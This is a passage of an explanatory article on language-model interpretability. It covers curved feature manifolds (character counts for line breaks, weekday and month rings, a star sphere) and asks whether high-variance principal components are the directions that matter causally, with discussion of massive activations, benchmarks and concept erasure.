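Here ρ is how strongly a feature is present, and v is a vector of length 1 that can change with the feature's value but stays inside that feature's own subspace. For colour, ρ would record how strongly the input involves colour and v would record which colour. If v is fixed for every feature, each feature has a single direction. If v traces out a curve or surface as the value changes, that shape is a feature manifold.

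### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a feature manifold concerns line breaks. Old emails, source code and scanned books often have a fixed maximum line width, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can predict where these lines will break. This is hard because the model receives tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. It has to count the characters so far in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

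*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) explains how the model decides when to break a line. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. If the next word should be "tin" instead, it fits, and the model writes it.

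To study the count more generally, the researchers wrapped a collection of prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. The half circle gave almost the same score, so we can't tell from this result whether the counts lie on a straight line.

They then averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas one would capture all of it if the averages lay on a straight line. The averages instead follow a curve that has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but extends through six linear dimensions. In the first three components, it twists somewhat like a helix.

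A dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, describes the same curve in another way. Ten of its features respond to the position in a line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the position lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten directions and the curve as two descriptions of one thing, but the curve is much easier to understand. A single feature, examined alone, would look like a detector for an oddly specific range of positions.

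### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to represent 150 counts. If neighbouring counts are a fixed distance apart along a line from the origin, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the transformer's rescaling steps remove most of the benefit of that length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts well, but it would take 150 dimensions and make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 120. A slight miscount would then change the vector as much as a large one.

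A winding curve is a compromise. Suppose the count sets an angle t, and compare a plain circle, (cos t, sin t), with a curve that also turns at double speed, (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2. Every vector has length 1 in both cases. A small change in t moves the point 1.58 times as far on the winding curve, so neighbouring counts are easier to tell apart. The cost is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. Two points an angle δ apart have the dot product

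(cos δ + cos 2δ)/2

which is 1 at zero degrees, 0 at 60 and −0.5 at 90, but climbs back to 0 at 180.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rebound, which they call ringing, in the model's own vectors. Nearby counts have similar vectors, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. They also produced ringing in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. Ringing can therefore arise from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions, even if the vectors represent nothing besides the count.

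### How attention compares two curves

The model represents line width on a separate curve. Each line-break token carries a count of the characters in the line it ends, and the model has to compare this count with the one at the current position. An attention head does this kind of comparison by multiplying the vector at the current position by one matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another, then taking the dot products. It copies the most information from the positions with the largest dot products.

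Circles make the comparison easy. Put the count i at the angle ia and the width k at the angle ka, and let the head's matrices rotate the count forward by εa. The dot product is then

cos((i + ε − k)a)

which is largest when k − i = ε, so it depends only on how much room is left. If the model stored each number as a length along a ray, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That grows whenever either number grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

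The model's weights do something very similar. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the vectors for count and width peaks at only about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. One particular head's matrices raise the peak to almost 1 and move it to widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern. One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

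Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations. On real text, it ranked a randomly chosen line-break position above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

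They also tested the geometry by changing it. Deleting the subspace of the character-count curve from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. These swaps show that later layers use the position on the curve. The swaps used averages for whole counts, so they don't show what a point between 42 and 43 would do, but the representations of counts a few characters apart already overlap. Probes that predict the exact count are typically off by about five characters.

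The pattern was less tidy in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped *Pride and Prejudice* to widths from 30 to 80 characters and ran it through the model. A smooth spiral appeared only around layers 18 to 22, much later than in Haiku. In the early layers, the averages looked like a line squashed at one end. Yet the character-count subspace had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5 than in later layers, including those with the spiral.

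Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined the eight dictionary features at layer 20 with the cleanest peaks at particular positions. Seven of them followed the activity of a single unit in the MLP, though the match ranged from loose to nearly perfect (correlations of 0.44 to 0.98). So the division of the curve into overlapping ranges comes at least partly from Gemma itself, not just from the dictionary.

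### The ring of weekdays

There are only seven days in a week, whereas character counts have many closely spaced values. Without looking for days in particular, Engels and colleagues grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders by how similar their directions were, then examined the activations that each group rebuilds. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in the activations rebuilt by one group, and the months did the same in those rebuilt by another.

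Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a feature for location might split into those two. A feature for a dog's breed might split into one direction per breed. A circle can't be split either way, because the horizontal position limits the vertical one and both are nonzero at most points. Real data seldom fit the definition exactly, so they scored how close each group comes to being reducible. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years were all among the 30 least reducible.

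To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on the circle, which is (cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7) for day n, and replaced the rest of the activation, outside the circle's plane, with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as substituting the other day's whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

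If the ring is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to something. Positions between days seemed to represent time within a day. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along fitted curves like this one closely match distances between the output probabilities that their points produce.

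Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the average activation for each day of the week and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. Such a curve can pass through any seven points, so it is not evidence of what lies between them.

In a sensitivity test, they moved the activation at layer 2 around the ring in equal steps and measured how the model's output changed. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. If the ring represented the days continuously, equal steps should have had roughly equal effects. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affected the state at layer 28, at points on and around the ring. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and each region of weak effect extended radially inwards and outwards from the ring.

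Earlier work had found that small pushes have little effect on the activations that real text produces, so weak responses are a plausible sign of states the model actually uses. Gupta and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how reliable this sign is. Part of the pattern also came from the output scores for weekday names, although a weaker version remained after they removed those scores. *Manifold Steering* produced its smooth changes by moving the activation at a late layer, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother change at layer 28, but when they moved the activation at layer 2 on the same prompts, the change again happened in steps. A late layer's activation affects the output probabilities fairly directly, so blending two activations there can blend two predictions even if the model has no state between Monday and Tuesday.

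A second test used sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. If position on the ring encoded the time, activations for times near midnight should lie almost halfway to the next day, about 26 degrees from the day's centre. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees. Early and late times shifted activations in the expected directions, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Nearly all the variation between the average activations for different hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

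The model stores the time of day along a direction outside the plane of the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large shift along the direction that separates late times from early ones made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse shift made it 1.8 hours earlier.

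Activations also mostly stayed in line with one of two days when the wording left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", though points between the days could have represented that uncertainty. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring, by 21 to 27% of the radius at an even split. Averaging could mislead here, because if some activations are on Monday's spoke and others on Tuesday's, their average lies between the two, where few activations are.

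In their last test, Gupta and colleagues checked whether anything in ordinary text fills the gaps. They used 49,678 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were spread over about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the gaps seemed full. Much of this spread came from the preceding text, which moved the whole ring without turning it. To remove this shared shift, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters.

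These tests are good evidence that the weekday ring is seven separate states in calendar order, though they can't rule out every possible meaning for the gaps between them. Weekdays are also probably the concept most likely to give this result, because no day falls between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### Where the shapes come from

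It is less obvious why the days should form a ring if the model doesn't use the points between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March appears with April about as often as October appears with November.

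Their argument builds on the earlier result that word2vec-like embeddings come from the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix M. With seasons instead of months, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose M has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, two eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, 1.4:

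(1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1)

Up to an overall scale, each season's entries in the two vectors are its coordinates, so winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points form a square in calendar order. Of the other two eigenvectors, one has the same entry for every season and disappears when we subtract the average. The other, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.2 and adds a small zigzag.

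The same happens with any number of evenly spaced values, because the eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sine and cosine waves. For the months, the strongest pair of waves goes round once a year and makes the circle, while weaker and faster waves add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between two months, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

1/√(1 + (πσn)²)

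where σ is larger when the fall-off is slower. Years in history don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

The waves also explain why linear probes read positions on a curve so well. A probe can add up waves of different frequencies to approximate a value that rises steadily with position. For points evenly spaced around a loop, the lowest-frequency sine wave accounts for 61% of the variance in position, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%.

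Karkada and colleagues deleted the entries for pairs of months from a co-occurrence matrix of 25,000 words, and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" wasn't.

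The proofs apply to word embeddings, while language models can also adapt a word's vector to its context. But these embedding methods produce the ring without doing any calendar arithmetic, so finding a ring in a language model is weak evidence that the model calculates with it.

Modell and colleagues take a different approach and ask what distance along a feature manifold means. They assume that for two nearby values of a concept, a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is some smooth function g(d²) that falls as d grows. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for small d

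distance between vectors ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the manifold is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the manifold bends. A straight line between two distant points cuts across the bends and has no such guarantee. Modell and colleagues checked this on colour names, dates and years. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, order along the curve agreed almost perfectly with the calendar, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

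They also suggest that bending is useful because it lets a dot product compute more functions, as it did when ReLU bent a line into an L. If a layer stores a temperature z and its square z² along separate directions, a dot product can compute −z² + 40z, which peaks at 20 degrees and could be used to detect "mild". So a curve might come from the statistics of text and also be useful to later layers.

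### Sparse autoencoders on a curve

A sparse autoencoder builds activations out of straight directions, so it can represent a curve in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several outcomes. A small, fixed group of entries can span the subspace that contains the whole curve, which the paper calls capture, or different entries can each cover one stretch of the curve, like tiles. Between these is dilution, where many overlapping entries jointly represent the curve and no small group accounts for it.

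In artificial data with known shapes, sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four entries were active per input, and began to dilute them when many more were. The team then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added entries one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group rebuilt the curve. The score kept improving even when the group had many more entries than the curve has dimensions, so these autoencoders were diluting the curves. When the concept was the year, many entries responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

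The dictionary as a whole therefore preserves the curve's shape, but the shape is hard to see in any one entry. This might explain why two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, since many different sets of entries can cover the same curve. Steering with a single entry is also often unreliable, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve.

Entries that cover different parts of a curve may not point in similar directions, which makes them hard to regroup. Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by grouping entries with similar directions, but when Bhalla and colleagues tested this method, it failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping entries by whether they tend to be active together or separately worked much better. It also revealed a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement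 error in scientific text.

Whether dilution is a fault depends on the concept. If the weekdays are seven separate states, a dictionary with one entry per day would describe them well, as long as we also look at how the seven directions are arranged. With character counts, we would lose much more by treating each entry separately.

### A sphere of stars

Most known examples are curves. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, report what they believe is the first curved surface that doesn't reduce to simpler features. They put each of 188 objects in the night sky, including bright stars and all 88 constellations, into 25 unfinished sentences that didn't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then fitted a linear map from the leading principal components of the residual stream to positions on a sphere, and tested it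 on objects left out of the fit.

In six of the seven open models tested, the map worked fairly well. The best scores reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, about the radius of a constellation or somewhat more. The probe is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the tested object was never part of the fit and the map used only four or eight components. The models are also unlikely to represent the sky as a flat chart, which would have a seam where its left and right edges show the same part of the sky. The leading components showed no sign of a seam.

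The surface is much fainter when the prompts ask about something else, such as a star's age or who discovered it, so it depends partly on what the prompts ask. Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't intervene on the sphere and leave open what the models do with it. The exception among the seven models, gpt-oss-120b, had a barely readable sphere, yet it placed more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for their coordinates.

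### From having a shape to using it

A model can represent concepts in a shape that suits a task and still fail at the task. GPT-2 has the rings for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would get.

A model's success at a task doesn't prove that it uses the shape in which it stores the concepts. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition, not by turning halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. Shabalin and Piotrowski found dictionary features that match the MLP units behind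 this addition, and removing what those features contribute reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answers of the closely related Llama 3 8B by moving activations around the ring. Moving August to May's place on the ring changes which month goes into the calculation, whatever the calculation is. The result shows that later layers read the month from that plane, but a model that adds 5 and 6 would respond the same way as one that rotates around the ring.

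To show that a model computes with the shape, we need to find a step that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues found such a step for the character count. They could see from the weights alone that certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the line width, each by a different amount. This implied that each head should respond most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and the heads did so on real text.

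## Do the directions with the most variance matter most to the network?

The directions with the most variance often do matter most, but we can't tell from variance alone. Variance measures how widely activations spread along a direction, and the effect of that spread depends on how later layers use it.

Suppose again that points have two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and that a point's label is the sign of the second. PCA with one component keeps the first coordinate, which has 90% of the variance, and discards the second. A classifier given only that component can do no better than guess. PCA doesn't use labels, but a network trained to predict them would learn to use the second coordinate and ignore the first.

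If the next layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the variance of its output is

9w₁² + w₂²

With equal weights, the first coordinate accounts for 90% of the output's variance. If w₂ is more than three times w₁, the second coordinate accounts for more than half. Training sets the weights, so either coordinate can end up mattering more.

A direction's importance can also depend on which other directions we keep. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, judge a set of directions by how much of a network's accuracy it preserves. Their completeness score is

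(accuracy from the chosen directions − chance) / (accuracy of the whole network − chance)

In the staircase example, each switch position accounts for half the variance, but knowing only one position doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, so it scores 0. Both positions together score 1. Yeh and colleagues give the same example with any number of switches, where all but one of the positions together still score 0.

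### When a few components are enough

Researchers have applied PCA to hidden layers for decades. Barez and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the state of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence.

Image classifiers provide some of the best evidence that the leading components matter. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 network that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. They projected the activations after each of its eight blocks onto the leading principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the result. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for every classifier to reach 90% of the network's accuracy.

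In the second half of the network, the components needed for this held only 20 to 40% of the variance. Harley and colleagues conclude that most of the variance isn't necessary for classification, and warn against the common rule of keeping enough components to hold 90% of it. PCA had put useful components first, but the share of variance was a poor guide to how many to keep.

The remaining variance may be redundant rather than irrelevant. Harley and colleagues attribute the behaviour of the later blocks to neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a point. Ten fully collapsed classes would spread their variance evenly over nine directions, so two directions would hold 22% of it and three would hold 33%. Ten tight clusters can stay separate when projected onto a plane, so a classifier might not need the other directions even though they also distinguish classes. Harley and colleagues'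 percentages also depend on how they scaled the coordinates, which they did by giving each one a variance of 1 before applying PCA.

In the first four blocks, the classifier that labels a picture by a vote of its ten nearest neighbours was most accurate with about 100 components, and the one that picks the nearest class average stopped improving at about the same point. The third classifier, a linear support vector machine, kept improving as lower-variance components were added, up to the full set. The low-variance components therefore contained information about the class. Distances mostly reflect the high-variance directions, but a linear classifier can give a low-variance direction a large weight, and so can the next layer of a network.

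### Simple features take up more of the variance

Comparing variance with importance is easier when we know how important each feature is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. They trained one output to match a particular input and another to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is much harder to learn. The networks performed both tasks perfectly, even on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output.

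*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of one network, it still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature improved only once they kept at least four components. Dropping the top components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature more than on the hard one.

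Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had found affect the output. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, except when they moved the activations very far along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller change, which fits its lower variance. A feature that is present half the time and moves the average activation by a distance a accounts for a variance of a²/4, so ten times the variance corresponds to a movement about 3.2 times as long. The output layer responds more strongly to the hard feature's shorter movement.

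Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more variance. Another cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods leave different intermediate results in the hidden layer. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of that feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

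Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones. This is partly because a feature that moves the activation by a distance a in a fraction p of inputs contributes p(1 − p)a² to the variance. If two features move the activation equally far, one present in 10% of inputs accounts for only 36% as much variance as one present in half of them. In transformers, features that appeared earlier in the model's output tended to account for more variance, as did features with more possible values.

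The bias towards simple features has exceptions. In one experiment, ResNets used more variance to represent an object's shape than its colour, although they learned colour faster. Some combinations of training method and dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

Variance can also make a feature more important to classifiers trained later on the network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues froze a network's activations and trained new classifiers on them to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The researchers also cite a study of ImageNet classifiers in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed.

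The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders. They are trained to minimise squared error, and reconstructing a high-variance feature reduces that error more than reconstructing a low-variance one, even if the network needs both.

### Directions that vary without any effect

PCA can also keep directions that later layers ignore. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to correct this with a method, LIB, that ranks directions by their effect on the next layer:

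1. Apply PCA and drop directions with almost no variance.
2. Rescale the rest so that each has a variance of 1.
3. Calculate how strongly small changes along each direction affect the next layer.
4. Choose new perpendicular directions ordered by that effect, and drop those with almost none.

They tested LIB on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Across the five networks, PCA kept a total of about 14 directions in the middle layer that appeared irrelevant to later computation, while LIB kept three. The difference was larger in the final layer, where PCA kept many irrelevant directions and LIB didn't.

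In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, LIB found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. Setting each picture's position along the LIB direction to the average for its true group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the network was clearly using that direction.

LIB offered little improvement when applied to language models. In GPT-2 Small, its first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text, and the others were about as hard to interpret as principal components. So ranking directions by their effect doesn't guarantee that each one has a clear meaning. LIB also assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which would be wrong if the model uses superposition.

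### Very large activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four such values among the roughly 40,000 numbers that a middle layer of Llama 2 7B computes for a short sentence. The largest was about 2,600, while a typical number was about 0.2. In this model, the enormous values appear in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

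Sun and colleagues changed these values at the layer where they first appear, then measured accuracy on several tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower perplexity means better prediction).

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
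| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model needs these values, but they don't need to vary. Across 100 texts, the largest value in Llama 2 7B had a standard deviation of 141, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary coordinates. Replacing that value with its average removed this variation and hardly affected the model.

These values can distort PCA. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,500 in a coordinate where all other tokens are near zero. That coordinate has a variance of about 6,200. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to only about 1,000. The first principal component then accounts for about 86% of the variance, but it mainly separates those few tokens from the rest. Leaving them out would give a completely different first component.

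The constants appear to help control attention. An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to copy. Much of the attention weight from later tokens goes to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained models with separate learned constants in the attention layers for this purpose, the models did not develop massive activations.

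*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the rescaling step before attention contributes by turning these tokens' vectors into nearly constant ones with few large entries. For example, if a vector of 4,096 numbers has entries of 2,500 and 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2, dividing the vector by its root mean square reduces the two large entries to about 55 and 33 and the rest to about 0.004. Any information about the token in those smaller entries becomes very faint.

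*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and make the vectors in later layers less diverse. Researchers are still studying the exact mechanism. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to a single channel that triggers the large output when its value passes a threshold. It also reports that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models.

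Language models also have outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. By a 2022 definition, the value must exceed 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers, for most texts. Sun and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of them held massive activations.

### A small share of the variance with a large effect

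*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) directly compares share of variance with causal effect, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the study calculates how a small change to an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives one vector per token at each layer. Together these vectors could describe almost any activation, so the study considers only sums of a few of them, usually at most 25, with positive coefficients. It calls the set of these sums the J-space.

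The researchers prompted the model to talk about each of many concepts, recorded an activation for each one, and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split each result into the closest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. At every token position, they swapped its choice for another, using either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder. The new choice entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space, so it depended on the J-space too.

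The researchers scaled both parts to the same length before swapping them. In the original vectors, the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part, so the experiment compares the effects of equal-sized changes rather than the changes the model normally makes. The percentages are also less surprising than they seem, because the researchers chose the J-space vectors for their effect on the model's words.

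The other 93% still matters for other tasks. Deleting the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on questions that require several steps of silent reasoning, to nearly zero in the most severe version of the test. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Across whole activations, the J-space never held more than 10% of the variance. A direction that is essential for one task may be irrelevant to another, so no single ranking of directions by importance holds for every task.

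### PCA in recent benchmarks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding a concept's direction in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. In the detection task, a method has to identify text that contains the concept, even when other texts use the same words in a different sense. In the steering task, it has to change the model's activations so that the concept appears in the model's answers. Another language model rates whether those answers remain relevant and fluent.

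The benchmark's PCA baseline uses the first principal component of texts that contain the concept, which is the direction along which those texts differ most. That direction needn't separate them from other texts. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the concept is present when the second coordinate is positive. Among the points with the concept, the first coordinate still varies most, so the first principal component lies along the wrong axis. If the coordinates follow bell curves, subtracting the average of the points without the concept from the average of the points with it gives (0, 1.6), which lies along the right axis.

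This difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and training the model further came second. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the claim that they can't beat simple baselines.

The *MIB* benchmark (2025) tests whether a method can locate an intermediate result, such as whether to carry the one in an addition. Researchers swap the part of the activation that supposedly holds the result and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. Principal components were generally no better than the layer's ordinary coordinates, and did very poorly on one multiple-choice task. Sparse autoencoder features generally did even worse. The procedure learns which components to swap and can choose ones with low variance, so the result counts against principal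 components as units of analysis, not just against the ones with the most variance.

The best method in *MIB* was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace until swapping it changes the output as intended. DAS has an advantage over unsupervised methods because its training uses the intended output. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes an unsupervised method that divides the activations into regions, each with its own local directions. This method consistently beat PCA and other unsupervised methods on two of the benchmark's tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions during training also brought substantial improvements in a competition based on *MIB*. A single set of straight directions for the whole space may be too restrictive.

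### What removing a direction removes

Another way to test a direction's importance is to delete it. If u has length 1, projecting it out of an activation x gives

x − (u · x)u

All activations then have the same reading along u, but a linear probe may still find the concept along another direction. To rule this out, we have to make the average activation with the concept equal to the average without it. A linear probe's average score for a group is its score for the group's average activation, so the probe then gives both groups the same average score. With the usual training losses, no linear probe can then do better than one that ignores the activation.

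LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, makes the two averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. If d is the difference between the averages, μ the overall average and C the covariance matrix, it replaces x with

x − d · (dᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀC⁻¹d)

Suppose the coordinates have variances 9 and 1 and averages of zero, and that the concept raises both by 1 on average, so d is (1, 1). An ordinary projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from each coordinate, while LEACE subtracts 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both make the averages the same with and without the concept, but the mean squared change is 5 for the projection and 1.8 for LEACE. LEACE relies mostly on the coordinate with low variance because a shift of 1 is larger relative to that coordinate's spread.

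Neither method necessarily removes the concept itself. In the staircase example, the average switch positions are the same whether the lamp is lit or dark, so LEACE would have nothing to remove, but a layer with a ReLU can still compute the lamp's state perfectly. In a language model, attention can also copy a deleted concept back in from another token's vector.

Deleting a direction can also remove too much, because any other feature whose direction overlaps with it loses part of its signal. Setting a reading to zero also removes its average value, which later layers may depend on, as they do with massive activations. If performance falls when we set a reading to zero but not when we set it to its average, the model depends on a constant rather than on information about the input.

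### When swapping a direction is misleading

Swaps avoid some of these problems because they use values from real inputs, but a swap along one direction can still create an activation that no real input produces. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, (a, b). The value of a is 1 or −1 depending on the label, but later layers ignore it. Changing b would strongly affect the output, but b is zero on every real input. The network gets the label through some other route.

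If an input has activation (−1, 0), replacing its component along (1, 1) with the component from an input with activation (1, 0) adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and changes the output, as if the direction had carried the label. Replacing both coordinates would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and found examples in language models. It is a particular concern for methods such as DAS, which search for directions that have the desired effect when swapped. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that reasonable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the reported examples resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions.

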